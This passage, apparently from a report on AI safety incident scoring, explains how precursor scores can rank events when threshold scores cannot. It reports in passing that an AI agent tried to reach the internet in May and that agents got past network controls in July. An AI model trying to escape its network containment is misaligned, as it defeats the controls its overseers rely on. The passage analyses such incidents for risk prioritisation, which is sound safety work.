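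Once a model has passed a threshold, the threshold cannot rank events, but a precursor score might. On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet and failed, and in July agents succeeded. If the two attempts were otherwise alike, the May score is the July score multiplied by the probability that the network controls would have failed. If that probability is 0.2, the May score is a fifth of the July score, whether the July score is one in 10 million or one in 1,000. The uncertainty in the later branches cancels out because both scores include the same branches.

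It cancels only when events share those branches. Suppose an analyst gives a finding about biological weapons a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The trial range for the July attack extends beyond it in both directions, so a safety team cannot tell from the scores which of the two to deal with first.
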